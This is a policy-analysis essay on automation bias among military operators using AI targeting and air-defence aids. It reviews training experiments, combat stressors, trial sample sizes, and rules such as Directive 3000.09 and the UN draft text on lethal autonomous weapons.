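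*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) investigated why several recent field studies disagreed on whether this training works. In a large study at a partner company, the training helped by periodically reminding employees of the threat. Its content made little difference because employees rarely read it. Even among the most susceptible employees, the problem was mostly inattention rather than lack of knowledge, so forcing them to complete the training did not help. Rewards did not improve their behaviour either.

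An earlier field experiment with 355 university students and staff, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), fits this explanation. Mindfulness training, which concerns how people pay attention, made participants less susceptible to phishing than training in rules for spotting it did.

Patriot soldiers already knew about automation bias when Drzymala and colleagues interviewed them. If their problem is also one of attention, a brief, regular reminder at the console will help them more than another lecture. The comparison with phishing training is limited, because operators have less time to decide than an employee with a suspicious email, and people can die if they dismiss a genuine threat.

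### How often to repeat the training

None of this evidence establishes how often a weapons crew needs a refresher. It does support a few minutes of practice before or during a watch, since the benefits of rare-target bursts and manual blocks appeared quickly and researchers measured them over minutes or hours. A longer exercise every two or three months is a reasonable guess, because most of the effect of the debiasing games lasted that long. But those games targeted different biases, and the researchers stopped measuring at 12 weeks, so how much longer the effect lasted is unknown. None of these studies supports an annual refresher.

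The updating model suggests measuring the time since training in tracks as well as days. A crew near a busy air route may see 500 correct labels in a week, while a remote crew may take a year to see as many. If the training fades because crews keep seeing the aid get labels right, the busy crew needs a refresher much sooner. If it fades because crews forget, the remote crew is at least as much at risk, because it has had less practice.

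The model also predicts that repeating the original lesson will achieve little if it only raises the estimated failure rate. After 500 faultless events, ten training events with two failures would raise the estimate from 0.6% to 5/522, or about 1%. A refresher must therefore also do something else, such as having the crew practice the check until it is automatic, introducing a kind of failure they have not met, or reminding them of the harm a wrong label can cause.

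A service could find a better interval between refreshers by experiment. It could train a large number of crews in the same way, then randomly assign each to an unannounced simulator test after one, three, six or 12 months. It would also test crews without the training at each point. The test would include both right and wrong labels, with wrong labels rare in one part and frequent in another, and would record what each operator opened before deciding. Evaluators could then see whether trust, checking or d′ had changed first. Each crew should take the test only once, because the test would itself be a refresher.

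## Whether the effects hold in combat conditions

A crew that still checks labels six months after a course may stop checking them under attack. Psychologists use the term transfer of training for people's use of what they learned in one setting when they are in a different one. Evidence of transfer to combat is thin, because the experiments on over-trust differ from combat in ways that could each change the result:

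- Most participants were students who had known the aid for hours or days. Some crews have worked with theirs for years.
- The aid failed within minutes or hours of the training, not months.
- Nobody was in danger, so a slow check never put the checker's own life at risk.
- No commander was waiting for an answer or pressing for a shot.
- In the Berlin experiments, the screen held everything needed to expose a wrong diagnosis. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such evidence.

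Researchers have studied some of the stresses of combat one at a time, mostly in people with no special training against over-trust. These studies show whether a given stress makes people rely on automation more or less, but they cannot show whether it would undo the effects of training.

### Lack of sleep

The Berlin researchers found that tired students were less likely than rested ones to follow a false diagnosis from a decision aid. They trained 32 engineering students on the spacecraft simulator, warned them that the aid could be wrong, and had each of them work one session by day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. Late in the second session, the aid gave its first false diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of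 the 16 who saw it at night. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

This may be because the students knew they were impaired at night and compensated by being more careful. Click logs show that they opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis at night, against 92% by day, and took about 23 seconds before ordering a repair instead of 20. But they also rated the night work as more demanding and responded more slowly to the icon they had to click, and those with the more automated version of the aid found it harder to go back to working by hand.

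People may not be able to keep compensating in this way. The students were paid €150 and had to get through only one night, and their task left them some attention to spare. The researchers suspected that the extra checking might appear only when the workload is fairly low. A crew in its third week of broken sleep may be unable to make the extra effort.

There is one small study of tired soldiers. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after a duty day that had begun at about 5:30 a.m. The operators flew an hour-long simulated mission with a target aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Trust did not differ between the groups on two standard questionnaires. On another measure, the operators who felt most tired distinguished most sharply between the good aid and the poor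 one, which would fit the Berlin result. But this analysis split the 22 operators into six groups, averaging fewer than four people each, and covered only how they felt about the aid. Wilson and colleagues do not report how often the operators followed its false alerts.

### Long watches

Boredom is a different strain from lack of sleep. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports an experiment in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours with a deliberately light workload. In one task, the automation put red boxes around what it identified as enemy tanks, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse the strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in size and gun barrel length. The automation was right 86.7% of the time for about half of the students and 60% for the others.

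With the less reliable automation, accuracy held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Accuracy fell less with the more reliable automation. The students accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations as time went on, although the researchers had expected them to accept more as they tired, to save effort. Given the automation's accuracy, the students relied on it too much at the start and too little by the end.

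Accuracy fell during much of the same period, so the students were not ignoring the advice because they had become better at picking out bad recommendations. Wohleber suggests that judging the automation's advice had become an extra task, which the students stopped doing as they tired. If so, a long watch could produce under-trust in one task and over-trust in another, depending on whether ignoring or accepting the advice takes less effort. Those students could answer by looking at the picture, so ignoring the advice took little effort. For a Patriot operator, identifying a track by hand is much more work than accepting the computer's label.

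The experienced Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed did connect fading attention with more reliance on the system. In a theatre of operations, Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, at least six times as long as Wohleber's session. Soldiers rarely monitor the system for that long before they deploy, so they get little practice at it. Instructors also have little chance to see how a crew's checking changes by the fifteenth hour, which a one-hour exercise with a surprise event does not test.

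### Time pressure

Experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. In a simulated drone task, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people under time pressure depended more on an automated aid for detecting targets. This greater dependence raised overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and lowered it when the aid was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time tended to ignore the reliable aid's advice and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure therefore corrected their under-trust, but people who accept all of a reliable aid's advice also accept its rare mistakes.

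In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone followed wrong advice from the AI. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

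A crew can only classify a track as friendly or hostile, so it cannot make a slightly larger error. The machine's stronger influence on judgment still carries over to combat. It would make no difference to a crew that was sure of its own identification, but it could lead a crew that was already close to firing to fire.

In two luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray. When an automated aid gave its advice before the inspection, people did worse with less time, whether or not they had the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, only people without the aid did worse with less time. This is mildly encouraging for drills in which operators identify a track before seeing its label, although people using the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

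None of these experiments was designed to frighten participants. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress moves people from deliberate to intuitive decisions. If that is right, operators under attack should be more likely to carry out a practised check than to recall and apply a lesson about failure conditions. This prediction is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it with weapons crews. Even a well-practised check takes time, which the Tornado crew may not have had.

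### Workload, stakes and commanders

AI aids also change how much work each person supervises. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets is similar, each person is now responsible for about a hundred times as many.

The effect of overload on reliance is uncertain. Wohleber describes an earlier experiment on the same drone simulator in which a heavy workload made people less accurate, led them to neglect more tasks and encouraged them to stop using the automation. Patriot soldiers, however, told Drzymala and colleagues that one operator sometimes has to do two crew members' jobs, and they thought that someone who did not fully understand the second job could fall into automation bias in a firing decision. Both accounts may be correct, because overloaded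 people drop whatever is easiest to drop, and in a Patriot control station that is probably the task of checking the automation.

The best evidence about high-stakes decisions comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of an AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the researchers say they found no evidence of automation bias in this context, but stress that this is a single study with clear limitations.

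The finding is a reason not to teach only suspicion, because some trainees may already trust the AI too little. It does not settle how crews behave under fire. People who approve fewer strikes on an AI's word than on an officer's may still trust both too much. The scenarios put civilians in danger, which gives a person a reason to hold fire, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 thought a missile was coming at them. The experiment also differs from accounts of the war in Gaza. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the paper's summary of reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Fast approval does not prove over-trust, but people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would after reviewing hundreds of targets in a week.

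Pressure from a commander is the least studied of these conditions. The accountability experiments tested pressure to be careful, and pilots did no better when researchers held them responsible. A crew may face the opposite pressure, with a senior officer asking over the radio why it has not fired. An instructor could easily play that officer in a simulator, and evaluators could count how many crews then skipped the check.

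### Trials with military personnel

Four recent experiments tested military personnel or cadets with automated advice. In one of them, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) trained the participants (*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*).

| Experiment | Participants | Training tested | Comparison | What it reports about advice |
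|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurault and colleagues | 40 French military aircrew | 45 minutes of practice | 22 untrained aircrew | Total errors, with both kinds combined |
| Wilson and colleagues | 22 US Army drone operators | None | A better and a worse aid | Stated trust |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | None | Advice from AI or from officers | Approval of strikes |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | None | Members of the public | Changes of answer after right and wrong advice |

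The French aircrew flew a low-altitude route in a virtual-reality cockpit. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target, with a picture and a statement about where the target lay in relation to a landmark. The aircrew had ten seconds to say whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong. After the first flight, 18 of them practised on 160 such proposals at an ordinary computer and learned after each one whether they had been right. The other 22 went home without this practice. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

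| | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

This tests whether the training transfers, though only to a fairly similar task. The aircrew practised at a desk with nothing else to do, and the benefit appeared while they were flying close to the ground. Hurault and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to the groups at random, but the two groups started at about the same level.

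It is less clear whether the practice reduced over-trust. Half of the proposals were wrong, so a person who accepted all of them would be wrong 50% of the time, as would a person who guessed. The errors on the first flight could therefore reflect either complete over-trust or an inability to do the task, and the published figures do not distinguish the two because they combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Inability seems more likely, because the aircrew took seven and a half of their ten seconds to respond, and accepting proposals automatically would not take that long. After practice, they answered 75% correctly, which implies a d′ of at least about 1.35, so they could tell good proposals from bad. They had probably learned a spatial skill that is useful for catching a machine's mistakes. The experiment does not show that they would keep using it with a drone that was wrong once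 in 1,000 proposals.

A related 2026 experiment on military cyber-intelligence work compared three debiasing methods with a control condition among 156 participants. Adversarial questioning was the most effective, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control, and it helped most when the material was ambiguous. That is a large effect, but accuracy again combines the two kinds of error, and intelligence analysts seldom have to answer in under a minute.

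### What an adequate trial would need

Armies know that the evidence is weak. A pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions, done for the Australian Army Research Centre, recommended more rigorous and controlled experiments. Such an experiment on training against over-trust would randomly assign whole crews to the training or to a comparison group. Assigning whole batteries would be better, because trained crews could not then coach untrained crews in the same battery. The comparison crews would spend the same number of hours on ordinary air-battle practice, so that extra practice alone could not explain a difference.

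The test would be part of the crews' regular simulator exercises. Evaluators who did not know which crews had taken the course would insert wrong labels without announcing them. Some of these labels should conflict with data on the screen, and others should be detectable only by calling a neighbouring unit. Some crews would face the wrong labels within days of the course and others after six months. The evaluators would count both the wrong labels that crews accepted and the right labels that they rejected.

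Right labels are plentiful in any exercise, so counting how often crews reject them is easy. Wrong ones decide how large the trial must be. Suppose that untrained crews accept 40% of wrong labels, roughly the rate among the students in several of the experiments, and that a course halves this to 20%. A standard formula gives the number of wrong labels each group has to meet for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level:

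n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.40 and p₂ at 0.20, n is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 79. If each crew encounters one wrong label, the trial needs 79 crews in each group, or 158 in all, for a single follow-up date. A course that cut the rate from 40% to 30% would need about 350 crews in each group.

Evaluators have to stage errors because natural ones are too rare. If the aid mislabels one track in 1,000 and an exercise contains 200 tracks, only about one crew in five will see a wrong label, and each group will need nearly 400 crews. Staging many errors per crew reduces that number by less than one might expect, because a careless crew tends to be careless every time. The table assumes a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one crew's responses to different wrong labels.

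| Wrong labels per crew | Share of 200 tracks | Crews needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 79 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 42 |
| 10 | 5% | 30 |

Giving each crew three wrong labels instead of one nearly halves the number of crews needed. Increasing that to ten reduces the number by another 12, but makes errors common enough for crews to start expecting them. Two or three wrong labels per crew looks like a sensible compromise.

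These figures are probably too low. Normal personnel moves break up Patriot crews, and if a third of the crews were lost within six months, the number needed at the start would rise from 79 to about 119. Researchers also tend to overestimate effects when they plan studies. Wilson and colleagues wanted 34 operators because earlier work had led them to expect a difference in trust of one standard deviation. They found a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people in each group.

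Measuring the effect of combat conditions again multiplies the number of crews needed. To find out whether tiredness cancels the benefit of a course, a trial would have to compare trained and untrained crews both rested and tired. Even if tiredness eliminated the benefit, detecting that would take about 690 crews, with one wrong label each. A smaller trial could test every crew late in a long duty period, with little time per decision and an instructor on the radio demanding a shot. It would show whether the course still helped under strain, but not how much difference the strain made.

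Few services could supply 158 crews in one year. They could pool results from several years of annual exercises, or join with allies who use the same system, as long as the course and the test stayed the same. Serving personnel already use AI aids in some exercises. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a series of US Air Force exercises in which the algorithms still sometimes proposed bad or nonsensical options. Nonsensical options are easy to reject, so evaluators would have to add plausible errors.

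## What armed forces require of training, and how much it can carry

Governments have written training into their rules without waiting for such trials. Official texts on military AI and autonomous weapons now call on states to train operators, and some cite automation bias as a reason. They contain very little on how to tell whether the training has worked.

### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires the heads of the services to certify that operators have had enough training to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also "periodically" review the training to make sure operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive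 sets no pass mark or interval for refresher training, and it never mentions automation bias.

The closest thing to a test is a review before a new autonomous weapon enters service, in which three senior officials must verify that the training, interface and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow operators to exercise that judgement. But this review does not cover weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, or supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit these exemptions. If so, the two systems involved in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024 would be exempt from the only review in which officials must look for proof that the training works, although their operators would still need the certificate.

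The directive is stricter about machines than about operators. A senior official oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the autonomy, and engineers must retest the software after changes. It sets no threshold for an operator's ability to catch a wrong label, and a software change does not automatically lead to retraining. Hawley described the same imbalance in Patriot's operational tests, where a hardware fault required a plan to fix it but a training fault did not.

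Under the directive's glossary, minimising failures does not mean reaching the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A service could not comply by teaching crews to reject everything, so a test that fitted the directive would have to count the correct labels that crews reject as well as the incorrect ones they accept.

It is less clear whether the directive covers software that proposes targets for other weapons to strike. The directive applies to weapon systems that identify possible targets and show them to an operator, but not to autonomous systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software connecting sensors to strikes should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Until the Pentagon settles this, the training rules might not apply to users of a system like Maven.

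The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the secretary would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would also harm training, because instructors can teach only the failure conditions that testers have found.

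### International texts

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is more direct. Kahn and colleagues quote its training clause, under which states should train people well enough to understand a system's limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The clause covers everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, so it includes commanders who rely on decision aids, but it does not define how much understanding is enough.

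A UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has spent years negotiating possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the provisional draft as of 18 December 2025, calls for training for operators and for those in the chain of command. Separately, it calls on states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The May 2025 version had "detect, correct or mitigate". Dropping "detect" matters because a state can't detect the bias without measuring what its operators do.

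The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This excludes aids that only recommend targets, although they give a person the most opportunity to follow a wrong recommendation.

The group revised the draft in June 2026, and its chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. During the drafting, one delegation supported the report's "provisions tackling unintentional bias and the automation bias", according to another United Nations transcript, so the draft still covered the subject at that point. Turkey maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. In November, states at the convention's review conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026),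 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Any training provision from this process is therefore still a recommendation, and one country can stop it from becoming binding.

| Text | What states or services should do | Test or pass mark | When to repeat the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Certify that operators have had the training | Certificate required, no pass mark | No interval; services review the training "periodically" |
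| Political Declaration, training clause (2023) | Train users and approvers to understand the system and mitigate automation bias | None | None |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Train operators and the chain of command; take measures against automation bias | None | None |

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the UN talks, reports that some participants wanted to add updates to AI systems as a trigger for retraining, because they were concerned that developers update these systems continuously. Retraining after updates would suit AI aids better than retraining at a fixed interval, although a crew whose software never changed would still need refreshers.

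British and NATO policies state the goal more generally. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Both phrases give people a duty without specifying what training would prepare them for it.

A pass mark for individual operators would be hard to set. Suppose an operator had to reject at least eight of ten wrong labels. Someone who rejects 80% of them in the long run would fail about a third of the time by chance, while someone who rejects only half would pass about one time in 18. A service could more easily set a standard for the course, using pooled results from many crews.

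### What the courses contain

In an account quoted by Kahn and colleagues, West Point says all cadets learn "human–machine teaming" and how to use AI tools responsibly, moving from basic concepts to applications. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was leadership on a battlefield shared by people and machines. The aim is "justified confidence", meaning that a person's expectations of a system match its real accuracy.

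That aim is close to the definition of calibrated trust, but it does not show what cadets practise. The published description does not give the number of hours or make clear whether cadets work with an aid that sometimes gives plausible wrong answers. The training is also general education for future officers, most of whom will later use systems that the academy did not teach.

Hawley's 2017 account of Patriot training is more specific about what crews practised, but it is nine years old and describes a system whose classification rules an instructor can explain.

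Outsiders can learn little about how an American operator was trained on an AI targeting system from the operator's certificate. Directive 3000.09 does not require the services to publish a syllabus or trainees' results. A certified operator may have spent days rejecting bad recommendations in a simulator, or may have only watched a presentation about the system's limits. To judge the training, an outsider would need to know how often the system was wrong during the course, how trainees responded to its right and wrong recommendations, and how long ago they took the course.

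### Four premises

The policy of relying on trained operators to catch a weapon system's mistakes depends on four premises:

- Training can stop operators from over-trusting the system.
- The effect lasts until the system makes a mistake.
- Operators then have the time and information to notice it.
- Commanders will support an operator who refuses to fire.

The first premise is partly true, since staged failures and Skitka's short lesson both reduced commission errors without eliminating them. These results justify official texts that speak of "mitigating" automation bias, but they don't justify telling the public that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Governments can easily move from the first claim to the second because the same sentence about trained operators seems to support both.

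Almost no evidence supports the second premise, because no experiment on over-trust followed people for months. A service could review its course every five years and still call that "periodically", although most of the crews it had trained might have moved on by then.

The third premise depends on the weapon and on how commanders use it. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it strike thousands of targets in a short period. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One reason is that reviewers may have too little time to check each target. A cell of 20 people working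 12-hour shifts has 240 hours of labour a day. If it had to review 1,000 targets a day, it could spend about 14 minutes on each, if nobody did anything else. That is long enough to compare a target with a recent photograph, but probably too short to find out who has moved into a building since the photograph was taken.

More time does not help if all the available information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Rangers officer, describes authorising his men to fire during a battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No decision aid had misled him, so training against over-trust in automation would not have helped. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions between the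 sources might have helped.

Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, but he is less concerned about air combat because he thinks the sky is uncluttered enough for sensors to tell targets apart easily. The Patriot cases count against that view. The Tornado was flying in the kind of airspace he has in mind, and a computer still misclassified it as a missile.

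The fourth premise gets the least attention. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same, which should make it easier to hold fire. But a missile crew that wrongly holds fire may get its own side killed, and Patriot crews had learned to engage early. Directive 3000.09 requires people who operate or authorise weapons to take "appropriate care", but has no provision protecting anyone who declines to fire.

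Commanders will also find it hard to support refusals, because most refusals will be mistaken. If an aid errs once in 1,000 recommendations, even a well-trained crew may reject about 50 correct labels for every wrong one. A commander who praises the refusal that saved an airliner but reprimands the crew for the other 50 will soon have a crew that never refuses. To support the crew, the commander would have to judge each refusal by what the crew could see at the time. None of the experiments on over-trust tested whether commanders do this, or how quickly crews stop refusing when commanders don't.

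### The hopeful view

Horowitz and Kahn make the best case for training. In an experiment they ran with Samotin, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public. According to Defense One, 88% of the cadets saw strong benefits in AI, compared with 73% of the public, although cadets were also about twice as likely as the public to worry about dangerous consequences. If training produced both the lower error rate and the favorable views, it would answer the objection that teaching people about a machine's failures makes them reject it. But these are opinions about AI in general, and someone who is enthusiastic about AI can still reject a good recommendation.

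Besides the evidence from the cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better aids therefore won't remove the problem, and may make people worse at catching the mistakes that remain. A military that keeps improving its AI also has to address how people use it, and Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue".

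The review supports the first half of that argument by showing that accuracy alone does not solve the problem, but it does not show that training does. "Human factors" also includes designing equipment and tasks to suit the people who use them, so the term could cover solutions other than training.

### The pessimistic view

Hawley had more practical experience with the problem than anyone else in this debate, and he became less hopeful over time. By his account, the training his team recommended did well in a small trial, but the Army did little to adopt it more widely, and in 2017 crews still struggled when tests departed from the script.

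The Army never delivered the course Hawley wanted, so its failure is not evidence that such a course would fail to change how operators think. But the Army could not keep up the training even after it had lost three allied and American airmen and its own experts had diagnosed the problem and recommended what to do. A government should therefore hesitate before making human control of new weapons depend on a similar effort.

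Legal scholars have a different objection. The laws of war require people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars, including Dorsey and Bo (2025), who warn that poorly integrated decision aids could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output. Such an operator could give the approval that the rules require for every strike without verifying any of the targets. A training certificate would not fix this, because people must meet the legal duty for each target, whatever training they have had.

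Kahn and colleagues reply that the fault usually lies with people rather than the software. Citing Dorsey and Bo again, they make an exception for organisations whose procedures instruct operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. The exception may be common. Patriot crews in 2003 were following their training when they trusted the label, and a staff that has to approve hundreds of targets a day may be under the same instruction, even if it is unwritten.

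### Interfaces and rules of engagement

Some of the most effective protections do not depend on an operator's vigilance. The UN draft lists limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, which still apply when a crew is tired. In 2003, tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado without any change in the Patriot crew's training.

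What looks like over-trust can also be the result of rules. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and they attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, an operator who approved a doubtful target may have been applying the commander's threshold correctly. A stricter threshold would then have changed far more decisions than training that operator to be more sceptical.

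Supporters of training reply that people still have to use the interfaces and apply the rules. Directive 3000.09 calls for interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", so even its design standard depends on training. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the standby safeguard failed because the tactical director did not have the system's mode in mind, which shows what can happen without training.

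Suppose an aid wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, and crews fire whenever they can't check a label in time. Suppose also that when they can check, untrained crews accept 40% of the wrong labels and trained crews accept 20%. The table shows how many friendly aircraft each group would fire on.

| Wrong labels that crews can check | Untrained crews | Trained crews |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 70 | 60 |
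| 75 of 100 | 55 | 40 |

The course halves the errors it can affect, but alone it saves only ten aircraft, because nobody could have checked the other 50 labels. A better interface or communications link, which lets crews check 25 more, saves 15. Together they save 30, more than the sum of the two, because trained crews make better use of the new information. A rule to hold fire whenever a check is impossible would save still more friendly aircraft, but crews would then not fire at any real missile that arrives too fast to check.

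How much training can help therefore depends on how many of the machine's mistakes an attentive person could catch. An analyst with a clear image and 14 minutes may be able to catch most of them, while a crew facing a supposed ballistic missile may be able to catch almost none. If so, training matters most for the commanders and engineers who decide, hours or years earlier, what the computer may fire at.
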